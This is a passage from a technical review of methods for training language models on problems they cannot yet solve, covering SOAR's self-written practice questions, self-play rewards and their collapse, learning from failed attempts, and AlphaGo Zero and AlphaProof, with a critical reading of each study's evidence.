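Even tests that can be written without a known solution may give little useful partial credit. For example, anyone can test a program for factoring large numbers by multiplying primes and checking whether the program finds them. A program that tries every possible divisor will pass all the tests with small numbers, but improving it to pass more tests brings it no closer to a fast method.

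## Letting the model write its own easier problems: SOAR

Easier problems can lead a model to its first success on a hard one, but choosing them often takes someone who could already solve the hard one. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) introduce SOAR, which has a copy of the model in training write the easier problems. The copy never sees the hard problems, and SOAR has no checker for the questions it writes. The copy's reward depends only on whether practising those questions helps another copy solve more of the hard problems.

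### How the teacher earns its reward

SOAR starts with two copies of one model, a teacher and a student, and a set of hard problems with reference answers. Each step of the teacher's training works like this:

1. The teacher reads a fixed prompt that suggests areas of mathematics. It writes 256 questions with answers, and a program splits them into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the student train on each set for ten steps of reinforcement learning. The teacher's answers serve as the answer key, whether or not they are right.
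3. Each trained copy attempts the same 64 problems from the hard set, and a program marks its work against the reference answers.
4. Each question set earns the average gain in accuracy of the four copies that trained on it.
5. The teacher trains on these rewards, and the student goes back to its state before the ten steps.

For question set $X_k$ and hard problems $Q$, the reward is

$$R(X_k) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\mathrm{Acc}(\theta'_{k,j}, Q) - \mathrm{Acc}(\theta, Q)$$

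where $\theta$ is the student before training and $\theta'_{k,j}$ is the $j$-th copy after training on the set.

Suppose the student solves one of the 64 hard problems, and the four copies trained on one question set solve 1, 2, 2 and 3. The copies average 2, one more than the student, so the set's reward is 1/64, or about 0.016. If the other three sets bring no gain, training makes all 64 questions in the successful set more likely, including any bad ones, because they share one reward.

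The student needs different questions as it improves, so SOAR promotes it when the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01, which is about two-thirds of an extra problem solved out of 64. A copy trained on the best current question set becomes the new starting student, and SOAR saves that set. The teacher then has to find questions that help the improved student.

### Results on problems the model had failed 128 times

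Sundaram and colleagues collected problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts and set aside half of them for testing. They trained teachers on hard problems from MATH and HARP, another collection of contest problems, but not on OlympiadBench. They then trained fresh students on the hard problems and the 128 to 256 questions that SOAR had saved. The table gives pass@32 on the test problems.

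| Practice added to the hard problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| None (direct training) | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| SOAR's questions, teacher trained on MATH | 18.9% | – | 10.6% |
| SOAR's questions, teacher trained on HARP | – | 12.3% | 12.0% |
| 128 random human-written MATH exercises | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| All 6,750 MATH training exercises | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

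On MATH, SOAR's questions added 9.3 points over direct training, which is 75% of the 12.4 points that the full set of human-written exercises added. On HARP, they recovered about 50% of the gain from the human-written exercises. Pass@1 on MATH rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, so the student still failed nearly all single attempts.

On MATH, the size of the human dataset hardly mattered. A random 128 exercises did as well as all 6,750, even though nobody had chosen them as steps towards these problems. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show that SOAR is closer to a large human dataset than to a small one. SOAR's result on HARP is more impressive, because its questions matched 128 random MATH exercises and beat 128 from HARP itself, which reached only 8.7%.

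On MATH, questions from the untrained teacher also beat direct training. Training the teacher mainly made it produce good questions more reliably. *OpenSIR* (2025), a related system, reports a similar benefit from training the question-writer, with accuracy of 29.6% when it trained alongside the solver and 25.9% when it stayed fixed.

Sundaram and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained model solved some of these problems on fresh attempts, as Qu and colleagues' model did. With a pass@32 of 7.5%, about one in every 13 groups of 32 attempts would have contained a success from the start of direct training. Plain reinforcement learning with such successes improved the model much more in Qu and colleagues' experiment, but they tested on the training problems, while SOAR's test problems were new to the student.

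With four times as many attempts per problem, direct training reached 12.4%, a gain of 2.8 points, but it still used less computation than SOAR. A SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, while training one fresh student took 8 GPUs about 12 hours, so SOAR's search used 16 to 20 times as many GPU-hours. Training directly for longer wouldn't have helped, because accuracy on the test problems fell late in the direct runs.

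*CompassPlay* (2026) independently reimplemented SOAR, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 46.6% to 42.2% on programming benchmarks and from 40.5% to 33.2% on mathematics. This is weak evidence against SOAR because it comes from a single run with five changes to the method. The run also lasted only 20 steps, while in a HARP run that Sundaram and colleagues describe, the first promotion came at about step 27.

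### Useful questions with wrong answers

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that only 32.8% of the saved questions had fully correct solutions. Teachers trained with an internal reward called learnability, which depends on how often the student solves a question, wrote more correct questions but helped students less. In the table, a well-posed question is complete and solvable, and diversity estimates the number of distinct concepts in 128 questions.

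| Source of questions | Well posed | Correct answer | Diversity | Student's pass@32 on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR's saved questions | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 | 18.9% |
| New questions from SOAR's teachers | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0–34.7 | 19.1% |
| Teachers rewarded for learnability | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 | 14.1% |

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure matters more than whether its answer is correct. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that varied questions with many wrong answers can work better than repetitive questions with fewer wrong answers. It doesn't show that wrong answers are harmless, because the teachers differ in both the variety of their questions and the number of wrong answers.

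A wrong answer in the teacher's key may have little effect on training. If a question's answer is 12 and the key lists 15, a student that never answers 15 fails every attempt, and the question has no effect apart from a small reward for stating an answer in the right format. The question does harm only when the student also answers 15, which can happen because the teacher and student started as copies with the same weaknesses. The third of the questions with correct answers may therefore have provided most of the useful training. Correcting the other answers and retraining on the same questions would test this.

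The students also had real answers to learn from. On MATH, they practised the generated questions for 64 steps and then trained only on the hard problems, with correct reference answers. A system that repeatedly trains on its own answers has no reference answers to correct its mistakes.

### Internal rewards and collapse

Most systems that write their own problems use internal rewards, which depend on the solver's behaviour on the generated problems instead of its progress on real ones. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use learnability. If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the question-writer earns

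$$r = \begin{cases}1-s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1\\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1\end{cases}$$

The reward for a task is 0.875 if the solver gets it right once in eight attempts, 0.5 if it gets it right half the time, and zero if it never does. The tasks, such as predicting a program's output, are about short Python programs, so running the program gives the correct answer. Training on them raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

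*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the solver answer each question ten times and uses its most common answer as the key, so it doesn't need the program. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match that key, the question-writer's reward is $1 - 2|\hat p - \tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for repetition. This reward is highest when half the answers match, and the solver trains only on questions with three to seven matching answers. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% in three rounds, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth.

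Answers can disagree because a question is hard or because it makes no sense. A bakery problem that leaves out the number of rolls per tray has no answer, so the solver's guesses may vary in the way that earns a high reward. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, used GPT-5.6-Sol to judge R-Zero's questions and found that the share of valid ones fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, only 27.6% were valid. After ten rounds, the solver scored 11.6 points below the untrained model.

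They also tested whether the invalid questions caused some of the damage. A solver trained on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, averaged 46.5%. Another solver, trained on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those 507, averaged 49.9%. Their own system, R-Quest, finished ten rounds 5.75 points above the untrained model. It avoided the collapse partly because its solver had first learned to recognise invalid questions from labels by GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model.

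Majority voting fails on valid questions too. *AERO* (2026) reports that only 35% of majority-vote labels were correct by its last round, when the questions had become harder. In *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which generates questions about videos with exact answers, majority voting would have mislabelled 52.5% of 7,420 questions. In 14.8% of cases, all eight attempts agreed on the same wrong option, so measuring agreement couldn't have revealed the error.

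SOAR compares rewards more directly. Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers with the same procedure but rewarded them for learnability. One teacher's students made little or no progress on any of the datasets. The teachers' rewards rose smoothly while their questions became more alike, so the reward alone didn't show the problem. Three runs are too few to establish how often this happens. The comparison also doesn't test *Absolute Zero* as built, because these teachers had no program to check their answers.

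That missing check may matter more than the choice of reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Python programs and predict their output. Some runs used a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to 67–71% under every reward they tried, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward, including one based on the true output.

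SOAR has no such filter for single questions, but its test on real problems filters whole sets in a similar way. A set that damages the student receives a low reward, and SOAR discards the damaged copies of the student after ten steps. Other systems check problems with field-specific software. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *CoEvo*, use a rule engine to certify generated problems in industrial, clinical and legal reasoning, and acknowledge "a real dependence on codified domain knowledge".

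### Discarding the problems that nobody solves

Several 2026 systems do not train on generated problems that the solver never solves. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, have a model write planning and scheduling problems and use optimisation software to compute the exact answers. They still discard every problem with a success rate of 0 or 1. *CompassPlay* likewise gives its main reward only for tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time.

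A learnability reward keeps the generated problems near what the model can already do. The problems may get harder as the model improves, but the reward doesn't steer them towards any particular hard problem. The model could get steadily better at predicting the output of Python programs without getting closer to solving a given olympiad problem.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) prompts the question-writer with each unsolved problem. It rewards related problems that are hard but solvable, and multiplies this reward by a score from a guide model. The guide needed help from the researchers, who repeatedly read the generated problems, looked for flaws and adjusted its instructions.

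Showing the teacher the target problems can also lead it to copy them. When Sundaram and colleagues gave the teacher sample questions in early experiments, it often copied them. In one theorem-proving run in *CompassPlay*, 96% of the eligible new statements were near copies of the ones in the prompt by iteration 75. SOAR avoids this by keeping the hard problems out of the teacher's prompt, but the teacher must then find a useful direction by trial and error.

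### What SOAR still takes from people

In SOAR, the model wrote its own easier questions, and the trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems. This is good evidence that a model can write useful practice questions for problems it can't reliably solve, but SOAR still depends on people who can solve those problems.

SOAR used the hard problems' reference answers to determine the teacher's reward and to grade the fresh students' attempts when they trained on those problems. The teacher learned only how much each set of 64 questions had helped, which is far less information than a hint would give, but measuring this still required someone to have solved the hard problems.

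The teacher also draws on human exercises from pretraining, which Sundaram and colleagues make part of their explanation. They suggest that a model unable to solve a hard calculus problem may still be able to write simple exercises on the chain rule. Llama may even have seen the exercises used for comparison, since it solved 60% of the official MATH training problems but only 37% of the test problems. Because of this gap, the researchers took their hard problems from the test portion. Some of SOAR's questions could be variations on exercises Llama remembered, and searching the MATH training set for close matches would help show how many.

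### Before the student's first success

SOAR can still have the zero-success problem because its reward also depends on successes. If the student and all 16 trained copies score 0 out of 64, every question set gets zero reward and the teacher has no signal to learn from.

SOAR pools many attempts. In each teacher step, 16 trained copies of the model make 64 attempts each, for a total of 1,024. At the untrained model's success rate of about 0.3% on MATH, this would give about three successes even if the practice had no effect. At the rate of one in 170,000 from the earlier ten-step example, it would give one success in about 166 teacher steps, and a full run has at most 200. A single success would also be weak evidence of which questions had helped.

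A teacher could earn a reward earlier if the hard problems came with partial credit, such as the share of tests that a program passes. *CompassPlay* uses another signal. It calculates how training on a new task would change the solver's parameters, and compares this with the change from training on known solutions to reference problems. If the two gradients are $g$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$, the reward is

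$$r = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

This value is close to 1 when the two changes point in the same direction. The solver doesn't have to solve any reference problem first. With 32 MATH problems as the reference, the method beat *Absolute Zero*'s reward by 1.5 points on programming and 2.7 on mathematics. However, it requires full solutions, which SOAR does not, and the 32 problems weren't chosen for being unsolved.

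SOAR can't calculate its reward if the hard problems have no known answers. Majority voting can't replace those answers on problems that the student never solves. A proof checker could mark the attempts instead, but the reward would still be zero until the student found its first proof. Sundaram and colleagues imagine a future model recovering the lemmas that lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was open when they wrote. If that proof were the only target, the teacher would earn no reward until the student had already found it.

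A more practical option is to reward the teacher on hard problems with known answers and hope that its questions help with others. The OlympiadBench results give this some support. Students promoted during SOAR's runs on MATH and HARP, which had trained only on generated questions, reached a pass@32 of 9.9% and 11.7% on OlympiadBench, compared with 5.8% for the untrained model. Their training used no OlympiadBench answers. But OlympiadBench problems, like those in MATH and HARP, come from mathematics contests, and the untrained model could already solve a few of them.

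## Learning from the model's own failed attempts

SOAR's teacher gets no reward until the student first succeeds, so it learns nothing from the failed attempts before that. But a failed attempt still reaches some final state, and it often produces an error message. Some methods train on that information without anyone supplying a solution.

### Hindsight relabelling

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) on a grid and has to reach (3, 2). It moves right, right and up, and stops at (2, 1). The attempt failed, but it shows how to reach (2, 1). Hindsight relabelling changes the goal in the record to (2, 1) and trains the robot on the attempt as a success. Because the robot receives its goal as an input, what it learns about reaching one square can help it reach others.

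In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested this on a row of bits. Each move flips one bit, and the agent has to produce a given pattern, with no credit for getting close. A standard algorithm learned the task for up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it learned the task for 50 bits, which have about a million billion possible patterns, without being shown a solution. The method only needs a rule for identifying a goal the agent has reached, which is trivial when the goal is a position or a pattern.

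Relabelling doesn't take the agent to a distant goal, though. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the agent must still reach the real goals by exploring, and that its chance of doing so falls exponentially with distance.

This limit matters more for proving a given theorem. A failed proof search usually derives other statements along the way, each with a valid proof, and *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (2021) trains on these as if they had been the goal. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) collects hundreds of new true statements from each search in this way, such as 2 + 1 = 3. These proofs are correct, but a prover that has derived 2 + 1 = 3 may be no closer to proving the original conjecture, whereas a robot that can reach (2, 1) can use the same skill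 to make the two further moves to (3, 2).

To relabel a failed attempt at a word problem, someone also has to work out what the model misread and write a question that the attempt answers correctly. In the bakery problem, the model's wrong answer of 2 would be right if the baker gave away a third of all the rolls baked.

### Training on explanations

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, keep the original goal and train the model on its own explanations of what happened. Their method, Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT), works like this:

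1. The model attempts a software task. It can read and edit files and run commands for up to 100 turns, and a grader then tests its patch.
2. The same model reads a record of the attempt and writes four short explanations. Each should name an important assumption or decision, the evidence for or against it, any correction, and when the lesson applies.
3. The model trains to predict the text of these explanations. The attempt is only part of the prompt, so training doesn't imitate it.
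4. The updated model makes new attempts, with no explanations in its prompt.

If $h$ is the record, $e$ an explanation and $T$ the total number of explanation tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{(h,e)}\sum_{j=1}^{|e|}\log \pi_\theta(e_j \mid h, e_{<j})$$

The formula contains no reward, so the training signal doesn't vanish when every attempt fails. But nothing checks whether the explanations are right, either.

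Light and colleagues suggest that learning to explain a bad patch helps a model write a good one because the model uses the same parameters for both. As evidence, they had GPT-6 Astra label the turns of some earlier attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten updates, ROFT had made 32% of the correct turns and 21% of the incorrect turns more likely. For GRPO, the figures were 44% and 45%.

ROFT also works on tasks that the model can sometimes solve. Light and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 such tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Its score rose from 44.2% to 49.2% in 20 updates, while GRPO reached 48.0% in 40. Using explanations from a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, led to only 46.0%, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on a better explainer. These gaps are small for a 500-task test.

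### What the model sees when it looks back

The record contains the task description, a shortened transcript with error messages from commands the model ran, the model's patch, and the grader's verdict and test output. It doesn't include the reference fix.

The test output can still reveal part of the solution. In one published example, a database library fails when a user's data has a field called "session", because the library uses the same name internally. The model renamed the internal parameter in one function and failed the test "test_no_name_conflict_on_get_or_create". In its explanation, the model correctly concluded that the function "_get_or_create" needed the same change, which the test's name had pointed to.

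The tests in these benchmarks come from the developers who fixed the original issues, so although ROFT needs no solution, its default form receives some information from people who had one. How much this matters is unclear. When Light and colleagues removed the grader's verdict and output from the record, the score on SWE-bench Verified stayed at 49.2%, though the model could still see the results of any tests it had run itself. But this comparison used the 767 tasks that the model could sometimes solve, and the grader's output might matter more on tasks the model always fails.

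### From 0 in 64 to a few percent

To test such tasks, Light and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on each of several tasks, with 64 attempts per update. On three of them, the first 64 attempts all failed. The table gives the solve rate after 40 updates, averaged over at least the last 1,024 attempts. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the probability that a model would start with so few successes if its solve rate had been at the final level from the start.

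| Task from | First 64 attempts | After 40 updates | Chance of so few early successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy, a mathematics library | 0 solved | 1.75% | 32% |
| SymbiFlow, a chip-design project | 0 solved | 3.29% | 12% |
| Django, a web framework | 0 solved | 0.73% | 63% |
| Pylint, a code checker | 2 solved | 12.00% | 1% |

A result of 0 in 64 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.6%, which is higher than the three rates that follow it. The starting counts therefore can't show that the model improved on these tasks. The SymbiFlow run is slightly stronger evidence because its rate reached 4.49% after 60 updates. The Pylint result is hard to explain by luck, but that task was not zero-success.

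Even if the solve rates did rise, the failures may not have caused the increase. Forty updates involve 2,560 attempts, so a model with a true starting rate of 0.5% would succeed about 13 times during the run. ROFT also trains on explanations of successful attempts, and those explanations can describe a working patch. GRPO could learn from those successes too. Light and colleagues' argument that GRPO can't learn from tasks like these holds only while every attempt fails, as Qu and colleagues' results with plain reinforcement learning showed.

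The first control is to sample 2,560 attempts from the untrained model. If all of them failed, its success rate would almost certainly be below 0.12%, and a later rate of 1.75% would be a real improvement. A second control would test whether the model learned anything about the task from its failures. One copy of the model would train only on explanations of failed attempts at that task, and another only on explanations of failed attempts at other tasks. If both improved equally, the model would have become better at software work in general, for example by running out of turns less often. A GRPO run with the same number of attempts would test whether the explanations were needed.

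### Error messages in place of a solution

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use failures to correct the attempt itself. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), works like OPSD, except that the copy reads feedback from running the student's program instead of a reference solution. For question $x$, feedback $f$ and the program so far $y_{<t}$, a possible next token $v$ gets the advantage

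$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one example, the model is asked to write a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and its program uses a range that ends at "n + 1". The feedback is that the list shouldn't include $n$. If the student gave the "+ 1" a probability of 90% and the copy gives it 20%, the "+ 1" gets an advantage of $\log(0.2/0.9)$, or about −1.5, while tokens the two agree on get an advantage near zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed program the same advantage.

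On recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Much of this gain depended on successful attempts. If another attempt at the same question has succeeded, the copy reads that program as well as the feedback. After 60 steps, students scored 48.3% when the copy had both, 42.6% when it had only successful programs, and 39.9% when it had only the feedback, which is all it has on a zero-success task.

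The feedback comes from two sources. Running the program produces error messages such as "division by zero", with a line number and the input that caused the error, and nobody has to know the solution. When a program gives a wrong answer, the feedback also includes the expected one, for example 22.875 when the program printed 6. As with other test suites, these expected answers often come from a working solution. Hübotter and colleagues count both kinds of feedback as environment output, so their comparison doesn't show how much the expected answers contributed.

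Agents that work over many turns may learn the wrong thing from a better-informed copy of themselves. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that students trained this way imitated the copy's confident steps without having the information behind them, and in the worst case scored below the untrained model. One student had to find an artist from a user's music recommendations. It searched the playlists instead, declared the task finished before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never set. The copy in these experiments read written instructions instead of raw error messages, so SDPO may not have the same problem. Su and colleagues' remedy puts the instructions in the prompt during practice and trains with GRPO. It beat plain GRPO in every setting, but the model that writes the instructions also reads a successful reference attempt.

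### Nine questions that the model almost never solves

Hübotter and colleagues also ran SDPO on one hard question at a time and sampled the untrained model far more than Light and colleagues did. For each question, they drew 2,944 attempts from untrained Qwen3-8B and ran SDPO five times, with up to 2,750 attempts per run. The published averages imply that the untrained model solved four of the nine hardest questions exactly once each and never solved the other five.

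SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of its runs on these nine questions. The untrained model had a 41.5% chance of finding one in the same number of attempts. Keeping the model fixed and showing it the feedback from its earlier attempts did worse, at 35.6%. The next table gives the average number of attempts before the first success, counting a run with no success as 2,750 attempts.

| Untrained model's record | Untrained model | SDPO, range across questions |
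|---|---|---|
| No success in 2,944 (5 questions) | 2,750 | 938 to 2,246 |
| One success in 2,944 (4 questions) | 1,466 | 1,795 to 1,948 |

SDPO was faster on all five questions where the untrained model never succeeded, and slower on all four where it succeeded once. Luck could produce the same pattern, because if all nine questions were equally hard, the untrained model would look worst on the ones it happened to miss.

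Hübotter and colleagues highlight one question that only SDPO solved, in one run after 321 attempts. SDPO averaged 1,987 attempts on this question, which implies that at least two of the five runs succeeded. Two successes in about 9,900 attempts is a rate of 0.02%, and a model with that rate would fail 2,944 times in a row more than half the time. SDPO also had almost five times as many attempts at each question as the untrained model, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one method had solved. A question solved once by luck was therefore more likely to count in SDPO's favour.

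The best evidence that a model can learn before its first success comes from a question that SDPO took 938 attempts on average to solve. If an unchanged model had a success rate high enough to explain this, it would fail all 2,944 attempts only 4% to 8% of the time. This result is suggestive, but it is the most favourable of nine.

The effect is much clearer on two easier questions. The untrained model needed 327 and 368 attempts on average to solve them, while SDPO needed 24 and 28, which takes only one or two updates. Feedback can evidently speed up the search greatly when the model already succeeds about once in 350 attempts. The copy solved none of the nine hardest questions, even with feedback from a first attempt in its prompt, so any progress on them had to build up over many updates.

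A fairer test would choose the questions using one set of attempts by the untrained model and then discard those attempts. The untrained model and SDPO would each get the same number of new attempts, and the results would include the questions that neither solved. Another run could test whether the content of the error messages matters by giving the copy feedback from a different question. Removing the expected answers would show whether SDPO can find a first solution using only information from the program's own failure.

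## Exact checkers and search: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof

In a two-player game, one side's loss is the other's win, so a program that plays against itself always has successes to learn from, even when it plays badly. DeepMind used this to train AlphaGo Zero to superhuman strength at Go without showing it any human games. It later used similar training for AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs. A computer can check the proofs, but there is no opponent.

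### From human games to self-play

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go, began by imitating people. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself and reinforced the moves that led to wins. The reinforced network won more than 80% of its games against the imitating network. The full program added tree search, which took its move suggestions from the imitating network because that worked better than using the reinforced one. The search judged positions partly with a third network, trained to predict the winner of games the reinforced network played against itself. This program beat the European champion, Fan Hui,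 5–0.

AlphaGo Zero did without the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random weights. For any position, the network gives a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a value $v$, which predicts the winner. Training repeats this loop:

1. Before each move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried.
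2. The share of simulations that went through each move becomes the search probability $\pi_a$, and the program uses these probabilities to choose its move.
3. At the end of the game, a program applies the rules to find the result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. The network trains to predict both the search probabilities and the result, by minimising

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

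The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The updated network then guides the next round of searches.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search finds that the second move leads to better positions and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The training target for that move is then 75%, so training raises its probability. This is expert iteration, with tree search as the extra computation.

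The search still depends on the results of games. If every game ended the same way, the network would learn to give every position the same value, and those values would not move the search away from the network's own move probabilities.

### An opponent of equal strength

Self-play prevents this because each game of Go has one winner and one loser. When a player plays a copy of itself, half the results are wins, at any skill level. A single result also carries the most information when the success rate is 50%.

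Elo ratings, which put playing strength on a single scale, show how much the choice of opponent matters. A player rated $d$ points below its opponent should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui has a rating of 3,144 and the final AlphaGo Zero has 5,185, so the weaker program would win about one game in 127,000. A player of its strength that practised only against the final AlphaGo Zero would face a zero-success task. But about 58 steps, each to a player that beats the previous one in 55% of games, would cover the same gap. Self-play creates these intermediate opponents automatically, so nobody has to design a curriculum.

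A player can keep winning without improving overall, because it could learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones, as in rock-paper-scissors. The original AlphaGo played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself to stabilize training. AlphaGo Zero generated games with its best player so far, and replaced that player only when a new version won more than 55% of 400 games against it. Silver and colleagues saw none of the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect.

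Draws can also weaken the signal. Strong chess players often draw, and if every game between two copies were a draw, the results would give them nothing to learn from.

### How strong the programs became

The table gives Elo ratings with five seconds per move and match results at longer time limits.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo | Match against AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | yes | 3,144 | – |
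| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | yes | 3,739 | lost 0–100, after 3 days of training for Zero |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 | lost 11–89, after 40 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | no | 5,185 | – |
| The same network without search | no | 3,055 | – |

Search accounts for a large part of AlphaGo Zero's strength. Without search, the final network plays the move it assigns the highest probability and is about as strong as AlphaGo Fan. Search adds 2,130 Elo points.

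The results show that Go programs don't need human games, but they don't establish that human games do harm. AlphaGo Master used the same training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it had handcrafted inputs as well as human starting data, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the human data. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network only to imitate human moves. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program beat it within 24 hours of training. This comparison doesn't show what self-play would have achieved if it had started from human games.

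AlphaGo Zero received little outside help, and none of it was about which moves are good. People supplied the rules and scoring method, a network suited to a square grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. They also tuned the search settings with an automatic procedure.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the rotations and reflections and used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, 60–40. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) therefore describes AlphaZero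 as slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero, but the match did not test it against the version trained for 40 days.

### A checker without an opponent

The survey by Yang and colleagues distinguishes the source of rewards from the source of tasks. In Go, the rules provide both, because they determine the winner and self-play under them produces new positions at the right level. In mathematics, a proof checker supplies only the rewards. Like the rules of Go, it applies the same standard at every level of skill. But a theorem doesn't get easier for a weaker prover, and playing against a copy of itself doesn't help the prover prove it.

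Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that mathematics, unlike a board game, has no single starting point from which self-play could reach everything else. Their system, AlphaProof, therefore needed a large collection of problems.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean. At each step, a network with three billion parameters suggests several tactics, which are short commands that simplify the goal or split it into parts. It also estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses both to decide which unfinished proofs to continue, and Lean checks every step. If a tactic splits the goal, the search has to prove every part.

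To get enough problems, Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It wrote multiple versions of each, about 80 million in total. Many translations were inaccurate, and shortly before the 2024 Olympiad the translator got only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems right. A mistranslated problem can still be used for training, because it is still a precise statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.

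AlphaProof randomly chooses whether to try to prove or disprove each statement. If a translation error makes a statement false, finding a disproof counts as a success. This creates more chances to succeed, but unlike self-play, it doesn't guarantee a 50% success rate. AlphaProof learns nothing from a statement it can neither prove nor disprove, because training discards failed attempts. Hubert and colleagues give such statements more search time, up to a limit, and return to them less often if they remain unsolved.

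### Training on variants of one problem

When search can't solve a problem, AlphaProof trains at test time. Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. It then writes variants of the promising ones for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of statements. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these and the original problem until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

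The table shows the share of problems solved on two test sets: 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. A TPU-day is the computation done by one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

| Method | Average computing time per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
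| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the Olympiad problems, the longest test-time training scored 14.6 percentage points higher than the longer search, but it used 500 TPU-days, 1,000 times as much computing time. Increasing the search time 360-fold added 10.5 points. If search kept gaining at the same rate per tenfold increase, it would reach about 56% with 500 TPU-days, close to the 58.3% from test-time training. Search might well level off sooner, because a fixed network keeps producing the same kinds of steps. Running search for 500 TPU-days would show how much the training contributed.

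At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of test-time training. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

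Experts translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, but nobody supplied the answers. When a problem asked for an answer, Gemini proposed 500 candidates, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones. It disproved 99% of them for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. It then had to prove that a remaining candidate was correct.

### What people supplied to AlphaProof

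| Material | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical text and computer code | about 300 billion tokens | pretraining |
| Human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library | about 300,000 proof steps | imitation at first, then 10% of every reinforcement learning batch |
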